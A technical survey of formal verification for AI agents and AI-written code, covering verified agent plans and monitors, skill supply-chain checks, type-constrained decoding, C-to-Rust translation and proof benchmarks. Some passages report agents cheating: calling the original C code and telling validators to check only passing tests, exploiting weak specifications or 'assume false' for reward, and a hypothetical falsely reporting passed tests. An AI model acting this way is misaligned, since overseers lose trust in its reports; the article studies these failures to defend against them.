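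The policy can still be wrong. In another of Meijer's examples, a user asks an agent to delete `foo.txt` and `bar.txt`, and the specification says that neither file should exist afterwards. A plan that deletes every text file satisfies this specification. Meijer adds a frame condition, a clause about what must stay unchanged, to the deletion tool's specification. It requires that files that do not match the requested pattern survive. The plan still passes, because it requests the pattern `*.txt`, which matches every text file. The specification of the user's task also has to say that all files other than `foo.txt` and `bar.txt` survive.

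### Plans checked before they run

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey from August, found no study that guaranteed, before execution, the safety of plans that agents assemble during a task. *Agentproof* (2026) can check whether an agent could reach a destructive tool without human approval, but only in workflows that developers lay out in advance. In November, *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) presented a system that checks plans a model writes for each task.

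The model writes its plan in a small language with states, conditions and tool calls. Dafny then checks that each call meets the tool's stated requirements, that the plan cannot get stuck, and that every path through it obeys the policy. Suppose an airline lets an agent cancel a reservation only if the customer booked within the last 24 hours and has not flown any of the flights. A model writes a plan that looks up the reservation and cancels it if it was booked within the last 24 hours. Dafny rejects the plan because one path reaches the cancellation without checking for flown flights, and the model has to repair it. These checks assume that the tools behave as their specifications say.

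The model that carries out the plan may depart from it, and Soteria also runs plans that Dafny could not fully verify after several attempts. A monitor therefore checks every tool call against the same policy. He and colleagues measured how much each part contributes on 50 airline tasks:

| Configuration | Violations, GPT-5.4-mini | Violations, Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 13 | 27 |
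| Verified plan | 10 | 24 |
| Verified plan built from reusable parts | 12 | 22 |
| The same, with the monitor | 0 | 0 |

Almost all of the safety comes from the monitor. Across 207 tasks and four models, the full system had no violations. However, He and colleagues counted violations of the same formal rules that the monitor enforces, so this result mainly shows that the monitor works and is weaker evidence that the agents followed the airline's written policy. A model had drafted the rules and people had checked them, but He and colleagues still found wrong and missing rules when they audited the results.

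The plans mainly help agents finish more work, because a blocked agent can look at its plan for another way forward. With Claude Opus 4.6, Soteria completed 88% of the airline tasks without a violation, while the best competing system completed 56%. Soteria cost about 80 cents a task, compared with 32 cents for an agent without enforcement.

Plans also help enforce a rule that an agent must read a file back after writing it, to confirm the contents. This is a liveness property, which a monitor cannot enforce by blocking calls. Soteria rejects plans that could finish without reading the file back, and checks for unmet obligations when the agent tries to end the task.

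### Who writes the policy

In Meijer's design, the organisation that runs the agent writes the policy. clauz3's *Guardians Synergies*, an undated design note from an open-source project, describes an alternative in which the agent proposes a contract and the user approves it. For example, the agent might write a program and promise that the program will email only two named colleagues. The software proves that the promise holds, and the user decides whether it is good enough. Nobody has to foresee every task, but the protection depends on users reading contracts carefully. When the note was written, clauz3's contracts also could not forbid secret data in a message to a permitted address or require an approval before a payment.

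| Approach | Who writes the policy | What software checks on each run |
|---|---|---|
| Containment verification (Moon and Varshney) | A model, from a fixed template; the developer sets the folder and the tool list | Each action, using code proved in advance |
| Verified plans (Meijer) | The organisation that runs the agent | The whole plan, before any tool runs |
| Approved contracts (clauz3) | The agent, with the user's approval | The whole program, against the contract |
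| Soteria (He and colleagues) | A model, with corrections by people | The plan, then each tool call |

Checking a whole plan can prevent an agent from starting a task that it cannot finish safely. Checking each action works even when nobody can write the plan in advance, for instance because the next step depends on the contents of a web page. None of these approaches requires knowledge of the weights of the model that writes the plan or chooses the actions, but all depend on the policy being correct.

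### Verifying skills

A proof that the framework calls only approved tools does not establish what those tools do. Agents increasingly load skills, packages of written instructions and scripts that often come from strangers. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) reports that in early 2026 the company Koi Security found 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 in the marketplace of OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework.

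*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) sorts skills into four levels. An "unverified" skill comes with no assurance. For a "declared" skill, a trusted signer vouches that it stays within a stated list of permissions. A "tested" skill has also passed adversarial tests, and a "formal" one has a machine-checkable proof. The framework requires human approval for fewer actions as the level rises.

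*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) describes how a skill could reach the top level. An analyser computes every effect that the skill's scripts might have and compares them with the skill's permissions. The framework refuses any tool call outside those permissions. A search through possible sessions looks for any in which something changes without an approved entry in the log. The publisher ships the results with the skill, but the framework repeats the analyses each time it loads the skill rather than relying on the publisher's results. In a worked example, a skill for summarising web pages had permission to use the network and read a cache folder, but the analysis found that its script also wrote to the folder.

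The released software is weaker than the theory. Metere's theorem assumes a sound analyser, but the software searches scripts for text patterns. It assumes the worst about commands such as `eval`, which run text as code, but attackers can still evade the search, as they can with AgentSpec's rules. The software also searches through sessions by trying every sequence of calls. This is practical for about eight calls, but the paper expects around 100 between the framework's own checks. These gaps matter because once a skill reaches the "formal" level, the framework stops asking people to approve irreversible actions within the skill's permissions, so a mistaken label would remove that safeguard.

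Bhardwaj's tool, SkillFortify, has a similar gap. Its theorem guarantees that a skill with no reported violations stays within its declared permissions, but only for the operations that the tool extracts from the skill's text. These don't include commands that a script assembles from fragments while running. On a benchmark of 540 generated skills, SkillFortify caught 250 of the 270 malicious ones and raised no false alarms. Pattern matching alone caught all 250, and an extra rule that looked for encoded data together with network access added none. Most of the 20 missed skills either imitated another skill's name, which nobody can detect from the skill alone, or hid the attack in a very short configuration file. SkillFortify may raise false alarms in real marketplaces, where harmless skills often run commands and use the network.

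These analyses cover a skill's scripts but not its written instructions, which act through the model and can mislead an agent even when no script does anything wrong. Checking each tool call still limits the damage, but Metere notes that the agent can also reveal sensitive information in an ordinary message, which requires no permission.

### What changes as models improve

Moon and Varshney argue that containment verification does not weaken as models become more capable. They compare it to a pressure relief valve, which opens at a set pressure whatever caused the pressure to rise. This is true of the theorem, because the proof already covers every action a new model could return. A developer can therefore install a stronger model without repeating the proof.

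The comparison works less well for the theorem's assumptions. A capable agent could search for flaws in the parser, the Python runtime or the operating system, whereas steam does not search for flaws in a valve. Those flaws exist whichever model is running, but a stronger model is more likely to find them. Effect exclusivity may therefore fail more often as models improve, unless engineers use the same models to find and fix the flaws first.

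Harm caused by text the agent is allowed to send is harder to fix. Moon and Varshney exclude deception and manipulation from their guarantee. An agent that may send progress reports to its supervisor could report that every test passed when two failed, and every step would satisfy the policy. Meijer treats words as a minor danger because they do nothing until a person acts on them, but people do act on what agents tell them, and the invoice attack relies on this.

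A stronger model can write more convincing falsehoods and find more harmful combinations of permitted actions, so the same proved policy may allow more harm. Developers may also loosen the policy, since they have more reason to give a more useful agent a general shell. But better models also reduce the work of writing proofs, which could make larger frameworks practical to verify. A developer who upgrades the model can keep the proof but should review the policy, because someone chose its permitted actions with a weaker model in mind.

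## Type checking the code a model writes

Containment verification covers the framework that handles a model's outputs, but many of those outputs are programs. Most compilers check a program's types without needing a separate specification. Type checking gives a guarantee that does not depend on the model's weights, but it is much weaker than a proof that the program does what it is meant to do.

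### What passing the check rules out

Type checkers reject programs that use the wrong kind of value. In TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types, the function `parseInt` takes a string, so the compiler rejects code that passes it a number. Type checkers can also find missing cases. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that wrote a loop to find a number's largest divisor but returned nothing if the loop never found one. The function's type requires it to return a number on every path, so the program did not compile.

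The programming language Rust also prevents most memory errors. In C, a program can free a block of memory and keep using it, or write past the end of an array, and attackers exploit both mistakes to take over machines. Rust gives every value a single owner. Other code can borrow a reference to the value, but the compiler rejects the program if the reference might outlive the value. The compiler often cannot determine whether an array index is in range, so it inserts a run-time check that stops the program if it isn't. Programmers can also mark blocks of code as `unsafe`, for example to call a C library, and are then responsible for making sure that code handles memory correctly.

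Some type systems give weaker guarantees. TypeScript's is deliberately unsound, partly to accommodate existing JavaScript, and a programmer can switch off most checks on a value by giving it the type `any`.

Ordinary type systems don't detect wrong logic. If a function that should return the first odd number in a list returns that number's position instead, the type checker will accept it because both are integers. Ubuntu has replaced basic commands such as `cp` and `rm` with Rust versions, and Botmonster Tech's *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (2026) counts 44 security advisories for Ubuntu's Rust tools, none of which concerned a memory bug. Types that track capabilities can rule out more errors, but showing that a program computes the right answer requires a full proof.

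### Checking the code afterwards or as the model writes

The simplest method, which TACIT uses, is to compile the finished program and return any error messages to the model. If no program runs until the compiler accepts it, a model that fails to fix its errors wastes time but does not weaken the guarantee. Small models can be very bad at fixing errors. In one of Mündler and colleagues' tests, Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with two billion parameters, repaired only about a third of the broken programs.

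The alternative is constrained decoding, which prevents the errors as the model writes. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it gives every possible token a probability, and software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Constrained decoding sets a token's probability to zero if choosing it would make a valid program impossible. Earlier systems enforced only syntax, such as matching brackets. Mündler and colleagues found that 94% of the compile errors in their models' TypeScript were type errors, and the rest were syntax errors.

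Let L be the set of well-typed programs and s the text written so far. A token t is allowed if

there is some text s′ such that s followed by t and s′ is in L.

An ordinary type checker works only on complete programs, so Mündler and colleagues built one for partial programs. It tracks the variables in scope, their types, and the type required at the current position.

### One step in TypeScript

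Suppose a model has written this much, in a variation on an example from their paper:

```typescript
function wholePart(text: string): number {
  const num = Number(text);
  return parseInt(num
```

The variable `num` is a number, but `parseInt` needs a string. The checker treats possible continuations as follows:

| Continuation | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `;` | Reject | The bracket is still open |
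| `ber` | Reject | No variable is called `number` |
| `()` | Reject | A number is not a function |
| `)` | Reject | `parseInt` would receive a number |
| `.length` | Reject | Numbers have no such member |
| `.toString` | Accept | Calling it gives a string |

The checker has to look ahead to accept `.toString`. It searches a graph in which each node is a type and each edge is an operation, such as reading a member, calling a function or applying an operator. Reading `.toString` leads from `number` to `() => string`, the type of a function that takes no arguments and returns a string. Calling that function leads to `string`, which is the goal. The same search applies when the code needs a number and the model has just written the string `text`. The member `.length` reaches the goal in one step. The member `.trim` is also acceptable, because `text.trim().length` is a number, but the model can't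 end the expression at `text.trim()`.

The search could go on forever, since functions have members that return further functions. Mündler and colleagues stop the search when the types become too complicated. It stays sound, because it accepts a token only after finding a way to complete the code, but it rejects some valid programs.

Checking every token in the vocabulary at every step was so slow that every test case timed out after five minutes. The system instead draws one token, checks it, and draws again only if the check fails. With Gemma 2 2B, the first draw passed 99.4% of the time. The process took about 40% to 50% longer than ordinary generation.

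If the partial program can still be completed into a well-typed one after every step, then any program the model finishes is well typed, whatever the model's weights are. This safety property doesn't guarantee that the model will finish, which is a liveness property and depends on the model. When the checker blocked CodeLlama 34B from using a nonexistent member, the model generated `.toString` and then kept adding string operations without ending the expression. Such loops caused many of the remaining compile errors.

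### The 2025 result

Mündler and colleagues tested six open models with 2 to 34 billion parameters on short TypeScript exercises from two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. When the models wrote programs from descriptions, type constraints reduced compile errors by 74.8% on HumanEval and 56.0% on MBPP. Perfect syntax constraints would have reduced them by 9.0% and 4.8%. The share of programs that passed their tests rose much less, by 3.5% in relative terms. For example, Qwen2.5 32B went from 79.6% to 81.8% on HumanEval. The relative gain was 5.0% for translating Python into TypeScript and 37.0% for repairing programs that did not compile.

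These figures come from a set-up that favours the constraints. The checker supports only part of TypeScript, so Mündler and colleagues first let each model write without constraints and applied them only when the result failed to compile. The constraints therefore could not break a program that was already correct.

### Choosing among well-typed programs

Discarding ill-typed programs does not make a model better at choosing among the well-typed ones. Let M(p) be the probability that the model writes program p, and M(L) the probability that it writes some well-typed program. If a developer discards every program that fails type checking and tries again, a well-typed program p appears with probability M(p)/M(L). The relative probability of two well-typed programs p and q is still M(p)/M(q), so a wrong program that was more likely than a correct one remains more likely by the same factor.

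Constrained decoding can make the choice worse, because it rescales the probabilities at each token instead of once for the whole program. It produces p, made up of tokens t₁ to tₙ, with probability

∏ᵢ M(tᵢ | t₁…tᵢ₋₁) / Zᵢ,

where Zᵢ is the total probability of the tokens allowed at step i. Suppose a model would call a helper function `isPalindrome` 89.9% of the time, call the built-in `isNaN` 0.1% of the time, and do without either 10% of the time. If the checker forbids `isPalindrome`, discarding and retrying gives `isNaN` about 1% of the time. But a token-by-token constraint allows the opening `is`, which has a probability of 90%, and then leaves `NaN` as the only way to continue. The model now calls the wrong function 90% of the time. *AdapTrack* (2025) reports a real case in which constrained decoding raised the probability of an unsuitable function, `matrix_power`, from 0.20% to 57.70%.

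*The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which type checking led a model to write incorrect code. TypeScript lets a function call another that appears later in the file, but Mündler and colleagues' checker does not. A model about to call `isPalindrome` before defining it had to write `isNaN` instead, and the resulting program compiled but gave wrong answers. The checker would have rejected 982 of the 4,231 compiling programs that Gemma 2 2B wrote without the checker's constraints.

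Biagiola and colleagues constrained every program from the start, using the same six models. Unconstrained generation produced correct TypeScript more often in nearly every configuration and was never significantly worse. They then tried TOML, a simple format for configuration files, with a checker that accepts its entire grammar. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on HumanEval and of exact matches in TOML when the models chose tokens with little randomness.

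| Model | Task | Free | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | TypeScript, partial checker | 35.7 | 32.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | TypeScript, partial checker | 82.3 | 72.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | TOML, complete checker | 31.3 | 48.1 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | TOML, complete checker | 40.3 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next 80B | TOML, complete checker | 62.5 | 62.5 |

A complete checker helped the smallest model a great deal but didn't help the newest one. Even a tiny gap in a checker can sharply lower a model's score. When Biagiola and colleagues forbade the optional space before an equals sign, the 80B model's score fell from 62.5% to 1.9%, mostly because it ran out of time.

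They also trained two models to write code that the TypeScript checker accepts. This raised Qwen2.5 32B's constrained score on HumanEval from 72.3% to 77.6%, below the 82.0% it scored without the constraint. The training and test problems came from the same benchmarks, so the improvement may be smaller on new problems.

### Building the program from its typing rules

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TyFLow*, respond to the objection by changing what the model writes. Their model doesn't produce program text. It chooses typing rules, and software assembles a program and a proof that it is well typed from those choices. Suppose the task is to define a function that returns its true-or-false input unchanged, and apply it to `true`:

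1. The goal is a program p of some type t. The model picks the rule for applying a function, so p becomes p₁ p₂, where p₁ is a function and p₂ has the type of its input.
2. For p₁, the model picks the rule for defining a function with an input x.
3. For the body of that function, it picks the rule for using a variable, and fills in x with the type `bool`.
4. The software now shows that p₂ must be a `bool`, and the model fills in `true`.

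At each step, TyFlow gives the model the type it has to produce and the variables available, so the model does not have to infer them from the preceding code. On SuFu, a small functional language, a model with 220 million parameters solved 24% of tasks at the first attempt when it wrote programs as ordinary text, 31% when the software discarded programs that failed to compile, and 38% with TyFlow. Compile errors fell from 83% to zero. In a subset of Java, the same model improved only from 10.4% to 11.9%, while a model with two billion parameters improved from 17.9% to 23.2%.

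This is some evidence that types can improve a model's choices as well as filter them, but the SuFu test had only about 58 tasks, so TyFlow's lead over discarding and retrying is about four tasks. Huang and colleagues also treat discarding and retrying as equivalent to constrained decoding, but the calculation above shows that the two differ. Using TyFlow with a frontier model would require retraining the model to write in a new format.

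### What this means for current models

Strong models now make few of the errors that these methods prevent. In the TACIT experiments, agents rarely had to rewrite their Scala snippets. Mündler and colleagues cite compile-error rates of 18% for OpenAI's o1-mini and 39% for DeepSeek R1 on difficult Rust tasks, but both models are long out of date. Most developers also could not apply type-constrained decoding to a commercial model, because it requires the probability of every token, which providers generally do not reveal. Some providers constrain outputs to a given data format on their own servers.

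For a strong model, compiling the finished program is therefore usually better than constraining its output. Compiling gives the same guarantee, accepts the whole language, and relies on a compiler that millions of programmers use rather than a reimplementation of its rules. In Biagiola and colleagues' tests, 0.69% of the constrained programs were invalid for reasons other than running out of time or tokens, so a careful developer would have to compile constrained programs anyway. Constraints remain useful for small models and for simple formats that a checker can cover completely.

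### Translating C into Rust

Compiler feedback has had more effect on old code. In *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust*, Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to translate six interpreters (programs that run code in another language), each 6,000 to 23,000 lines long. Their system, Reboot, strips the C program down to a minimal version, translates that, and then restores one group of features at a time, compiling and testing at every stage. Each translation took 28 to 90 hours, cost $460 to $1,780, and needed at most 11 short interventions by a person. The translations contain no `unsafe` blocks, but most ran somewhat slower than the originals.

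All six translations passed every test the agents could see, but only 62% to 92% of the tests they had never seen. The types guarantee memory safety, but nothing comparable guarantees that the new program behaves like the old one. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Translator vs. Challenger*, give an example of a translation error that still compiles. C marks the end of a string with a zero byte, and the Rust code may be inconsistent about whether that byte counts towards the length. Their system learns rules from past failures and tests them on programs designed to break them. In relative terms, it improved on the best competing system's accuracy by 23.1% for syntax and 15.9% for behaviour.

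To measure security, Wang, Paulsen and colleagues put 20 known vulnerabilities back into mujs, a JavaScript interpreter, and translated it into Rust. Fifteen involved memory errors. None of these could corrupt memory in the Rust version, although four caused another failure, such as a crash. The other five were logic errors or runaway recursion. Two of these survived the translation and three disappeared, perhaps because the agents had redesigned the code or because the model had seen the published fixes in training.

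The agents sometimes cheated. In a run without the staged approach, one agent made the Rust program call the original C program instead of translating the C code. Such a program can pass the type check and the tests while keeping all of the C program's memory bugs, so someone must also check what the code is allowed to run. In a later attempt, the managing agent told the validating agents to check only the tests that already passed.

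Companies have begun to use AI translations in production. Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* describes an AI-assisted Rust rewrite of giflib, a C library that decodes GIF images. *谷歌Gemini AI助C程式碼移植Rust 意外揪出零日漏洞* (何, 2026) reports that the library had about 3,000 lines and that engineers had to correct some of Gemini's code by hand, especially where it exchanged data with C. They compared the two versions on more than 30 million real GIFs and ran 200 million automated tests on unusual inputs. The tests found an out-of-bounds write in the C version. Outside researchers later reported the same flaw, but Google had already switched to the Rust version and was not affected.

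Google then removed the sandboxes that had isolated image decoding, which reduced delays. This shows that a type system can replace some sandboxing, but the change also removed a second line of defence. Protection now depends on the Rust compiler and on the code that connects the library to C, where the compiler cannot check that the C side handles memory correctly.

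## Proving AI-written programs correct

Type checkers can miss errors in a program's logic. Ruling out those errors requires a specification of what the program should compute and a proof that it always does so. Deductive verification turns the program and its specification into logical formulas, which software or a person then proves. When an AI model writes the program, it can also write most of the proof.

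### Dividing by repeated subtraction

A simple way to divide x by y is to keep subtracting y from x until less than y remains. In 1969, the computer scientist Tony Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, used this example to demonstrate rules for proving facts about programs. Hoare wrote P {Q} R to mean that if condition P holds before program Q starts, then condition R holds when Q finishes. P is the precondition and R is the postcondition. In Dafny, the division program looks like this:

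```dafny
method Divide(x: int, y: int) returns (q: int, r: int)
  requires x >= 0 && y > 0
  ensures  x == q * y + r && 0 <= r < y
{
  q := 0;
  r := x;
  while r >= y
    invariant x == q * y + r && r >= 0
    decreases r
  {
    q := q + 1;
    r := r - y;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line contains the precondition, and the `ensures` line the postcondition. If x is 17 and y is 5, the values of (q, r) are (0, 17), (1, 12), (2, 7) and (3, 2), and 5q + r = 17 for each pair. The invariant is the general form of this equation for all inputs, so a short proof can cover a loop that may run any number of times.

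Dafny works backwards from what must be true after each assignment. For x = q·y + r to hold after the program adds 1 to q and subtracts y from r, the equation x = (q + 1)·y + (r − y) must hold beforehand. Using this rule throughout the program leaves four conditions to prove for all integers:

1. The invariant holds when the loop starts: if x ≥ 0 and y > 0, then x = 0·y + x and x ≥ 0.
2. Each pass through the loop preserves the invariant: if x = q·y + r, r ≥ 0 and r ≥ y, then x = (q + 1)·y + (r − y) and r − y ≥ 0.
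3. The answer is right when the loop stops: if x = q·y + r, r ≥ 0 and r < y, then x = q·y + r and 0 ≤ r < y.
4. The loop does stop: if r ≥ y and y > 0, then 0 ≤ r − y < r.

The first and third conditions are immediate. For the second, (q + 1)·y + (r − y) expands to q·y + y + r − y, which is q·y + r. The fourth condition means that the integer r gets smaller on every pass but never drops below zero, so the loop must finish. Hoare's proof did not cover termination, so it did not need y to be positive. If y is zero, the loop never finishes, and any claim about what is true when it finishes holds trivially. Filliâtre's *Euclidean division* gives a version for the verifier Why3 that also proves termination.

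Dafny passes each condition to a solver, which looks for values that would make it false. Suppose the program said `while r > y` instead. It would still divide 17 by 5 correctly, so a test with those numbers would pass. But the loop could now stop with r equal to y, which breaks the third condition. For example, dividing 10 by 5 would return a quotient of 1 and a remainder of 5.

### Generating, checking and repairing

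Vericoding means having an AI model produce a program together with a proof that it meets a formal specification. The parts of the division example would then come from different places:

| Part | Supplied by | Result of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition and postcondition | A person | The proof may guarantee the wrong thing |
| Program | The model | The verifier rejects it |
| Invariant and decreasing quantity | The model | The verifier rejects the program, even if it is correct |
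| The four conditions | The verifier | A bad program may pass |
| Proofs of the conditions | The solver | A bad program may pass |

*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple loop to generate code and proofs. A script gives the model a file containing the specification, with gaps for the code and proof. The model fills the gaps, and the script searches its text for known ways of cheating. The verifier then checks the whole file. If either check fails, the model receives the error messages and tries again, up to five attempts in total on most tasks.

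The script has to search for cheating because verifiers let people postpone a proof. In Dafny, a model could write `assume false`, and the verifier would accept any program because everything follows from a false assumption. In Lean, the word `sorry` takes the place of a missing proof. The script also has to prevent the model from changing the specification, for instance by replacing the postcondition with `true`. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of accepted solutions by hand and found no cheating that the script had missed, although some specifications were too weak.

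As with proof-carrying code, nobody needs to trust the model once a person has fixed the specification and the checks. The script discards any text that fails a check, so the guarantee holds whatever the model outputs. A weaker model will just fail more often. Users do have to trust the script, in addition to the usual specification, verifier, compiler and hardware.

Developers can also use the checker's verdict to train a model. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) rewarded open models for producing Dafny programs that passed the checker. In the first experiment, the success rate rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, partly because the models learned to exploit weak specifications. Tan then removed the tasks with such specifications and let the models respond to error messages, and the success rate rose less, from 9.7% to 31.1%.

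### Solvers, proof assistants and bounded checks

With an automated verifier such as Dafny, a person or model writes two lines of annotation for the division program, and the solver completes the proof. On harder programs the solver may fail to find a proof, and someone has to guide it with extra assertions. Proof assistants require the person or model to write more of the proof. Tan reports that published verification projects often have 3 to 10 lines of proof for each line of code.

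Proof assistants usually have a smaller trusted base than automated verifiers. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, told Lorica (2026) in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* that only the proof kernel has to be correct for a Lean proof to be trustworthy, and that people can check the same proof with several independently written kernels. With an automated verifier, people usually have to trust both a large solver and the code that generates the verification conditions.

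In the essay *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, de Moura (2026) also argues that proof assistants suit AI models better than "push-button" solvers do. His reasons are that a proof assistant shows the remaining goal after each step, while a solver returns only pass or fail, and that a solver's proofs may break when the solver changes. This overstates the difference, because Dafny reports which condition it could not prove. In 2025, models were much better at Dafny than at Lean, but Bursuc and colleagues' experiment was not a good test of de Moura's claim, because it let a model see Lean's response only five times per task, while a person writing Lean sees it constantly.

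Bounded model checking needs no invariants because it examines runs only up to a set length. If the checker unrolls the division loop ten times, it can cover every input with a quotient of at most 10. It would immediately find the error in `while r > y`, but it would not cover dividing 1,000 by 3, which takes 333 passes. Bounded checking therefore works well for finding bugs but generally does not prove a program correct.

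Large programs are difficult to check this way because the combined formula becomes too big, and checking each function separately requires a specification for each one. In *Agentic Model Checking*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) have AI agents propose these specifications. One of their examples is a C function that reads four bytes from an address without checking that four bytes are available. The agent first proposes the precondition that the address is not null. The checker finds a counterexample in which only three bytes are readable. No caller in the project can supply that input, so the agent proposes the stronger precondition that four bytes are readable. The solver checks that the visible callers satisfy it, then checks the function again.

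Without the check on callers, an agent could hide any bug by adding a precondition that excludes it. Even with the check, another program might call the function with a short buffer. A clean result therefore depends on both the bound and specifications that a model wrote. Bug reports are more reliable, because the system tries to reproduce each failure by running the code.

On 29 Linux driver tasks that each contained a reachable error, the model checker CBMC found 10 errors by itself and 18 with the agents. Sun and colleagues also ran their system on VibeOS, a small operating system written largely by AI, where it reported 43 possible bugs, 21 of which manual review confirmed. They estimate the cost at about 15 cents per function. They have also proposed 42 Linux fixes based on the system's findings, and kernel developers had merged 14 by 23 November 2026.

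### Scores on single functions

Each of the 782 tasks in the benchmark DafnyBench supplies a program and its specification, and the model has to add the annotations that Dafny needs. The best model in June 2024, Claude Opus 3, succeeded on 68%. In 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 reached 89%, and at least one of the models that Bursuc and colleagues tested solved 96%.

Vericoding is harder, because the model has to write the program too. In September 2025, Bursuc and colleagues reported these results for nine models:

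| Language | Best single model | Success rate | Solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus | GPT-5 | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | GPT-5 | 17.9% | 26.8% |

The difference between languages probably has several causes. Verus programs use Rust's ordinary integers, so the proof has to rule out overflow, while Dafny's integers have no size limit. Bursuc and colleagues suggest that models had mostly learned Lean from mathematics and had seen little verified code. They also found that longer solutions failed more often and that giving the models an English description did not help. Most of the tasks involved a single function and needed fewer than 100 lines of code. These scores are more than a year old, and several later experiments used much stronger models.

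### Whole repositories

In real software, functions depend on one another, so a change to one can invalidate proofs about many others. In August 2026, *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues) tested agents on this problem with 43 Lean projects adapted from Python libraries and existing verified software. Together the projects have 743 functions to implement and 2,705 specifications to prove. A typical specification, for a bank ledger, requires a new account to have a balance of zero. Agents had 90 minutes for each project, and a project counted as solved only if the agent proved every specification.

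| Model | Solved when writing code and proofs | Solved when writing proofs only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra-high effort | 27 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5, medium effort | 2 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 | 2 |

The best configuration proved 87.3% of the individual specifications but left 16 projects unfinished. Nine of these had more than ten specifications left to prove, so the agent was usually not close to finishing. Its code may violate any specification that the agent could not prove.

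The main difficulty was organising the proofs. Suppose a bank program handles deposits, transfers and account closures. The proofs about all three may need the fact that changing one balance doesn't change the others. An agent that proves this once, as a lemma, can use it in all three. In the solved projects, lemmas like this made up about 70% of the lines of proof, and nearly every solution used some lemma for more than one specification. Agents writing both code and proofs succeeded 83.9% of the time when a specification needed no lemmas, but only 50.6% of the time when it needed a chain of four or more, each depending on the one before.

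Agents also made little use of their freedom to change the code. They usually settled on a program early and spent the remaining time on proofs, even when a simpler program would have been easier to verify. In five cases, an agent replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler one and proved all 250 specifications, compared with 201 when it had to use the original code. The simpler programs were correct but less efficient.

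Of the specifications that the best configuration failed to prove, 14% failed because the grader rejected the submission as cheating. To guard against this, Ye and colleagues copied only the permitted parts of each submission into a fresh project and rejected any proof that relied on unapproved axioms.

The time limit accounts for some of the failures, as both Claude models were still writing proofs when it expired. Vero also predates Claude Fable 5.2, so it probably understates what current models can do. Agents may do better when they can design a whole project themselves. *Lean for AI, AI for Lean* (de Moura, 2026) describes how ten agents built a small programming language in a weekend, with about 7,400 lines of Lean and 52 proved theorems. De Moura wrote none of the code, but told one stuck agent to read the documentation.

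### When experts supply the lemmas

*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, July 2026) tested what models can do when someone else has already organised the proofs. The experiment used Iris, a Rocq (formerly Coq) library for reasoning about concurrent programs. Kan, Kan and Ertel removed the proofs of all 4,257 lemmas in its four core modules but kept the statements, and Claude Opus 4.7 proved every lemma.

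The Aria system gives the agent one lemma at a time and lets it choose its own approach. Coq checks each attempt and, if it fails, returns the line where it failed, the error message and the remaining goal. Aria stops any proof step that runs for more than five minutes and rejects proofs that add axioms or drop lemmas. The agent proved 79.2% of the lemmas on its first attempt and never needed more than 28 of the 30 permitted retries. The run took about 380 hours of model time, an average of just over five minutes per lemma, though the hardest took 4.7 hours.

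Iris has been public for years, so the model may have seen many of the original proofs in training. Kan and colleagues report that, apart from trivial cases, the model's proofs differed from the originals. The model also proved 72 lemmas from an unfinished Lean version of Iris. These lemmas had no existing Lean proofs, though similar proofs existed in Coq. If the model did memorise proofs, the result would be a worse guide to how it performs on new software, but the proofs would still be valid.

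In Iris, people had already decided which lemmas to prove, stated them precisely and put them in a useful order, which is the work that agents failed to do in Vero. The Lean lemmas offer some further evidence that this preparation matters. The Lean version divides the material into 72 lemmas and the Coq version into 49, and the agent's first-attempt success rate was 90.3% in Lean and 75.5% in Coq.

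### Concurrent code

Vero contains almost no concurrent software, in which several threads share memory. Two threads that each take ten steps can interleave in 184,756 ways, and a bug may occur in only a few of them, so testing easily misses it. A proof can cover every interleaving, but it needs an invariant that holds no matter which thread runs next.

For example, suppose two threads each add 1 to a shared counter c that starts at zero. To prove that c ends at 2, a programmer can introduce two variables, a and b, to record how much each thread has added. The invariant is c = a + b. These variables exist only in the proof, and programmers call the code that updates them ghost code. Each update to a or b has to happen at the same moment as the change to c, or another thread could observe a state where the invariant is false.

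*VerusWeave* (Ribeiro, Afonso et al., 2026) tests whether agents can restore ghost code and proofs removed from existing concurrent Verus programs. The agents could not change the programs or specifications, and had 20 minutes for each task. Using GPT-5.6 Luna in four agent frameworks, they completed 75% to 85% of 75 small tasks, but only 29% to 47% of 17 larger tasks, each of which removed all the selected proofs from a module at once. Every agent failed the same seven small tasks, and in all seven the missing code accompanied an atomic operation, a change to memory that no other thread can interrupt. Two agents using Claude Sonnet 4.6 later solved five of those seven.

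These results seem to conflict with Aria's, which also include proofs of all 217 lemmas in a set about Rust's standard library, some about locks and other tools for sharing data between threads. But Aria had far more time and received precise lemma statements, while the VerusWeave agents used only medium reasoning effort. As in Vero, the agents had the most trouble coordinating many proofs. Concurrency makes that harder, because changing one thread's ghost code can break an invariant that the other threads rely on. Neither experiment required agents to write new concurrent programs.

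### The changing cost of proof

Hoare argued in 1969 that proofs would save money. Testing often took more than half the time spent on a project, and the mistakes it missed could cost far more. He expected proofs to become worthwhile once better techniques existed, but for decades they remained too expensive for most software. Verifying seL4 took about half a person-day per line of C.

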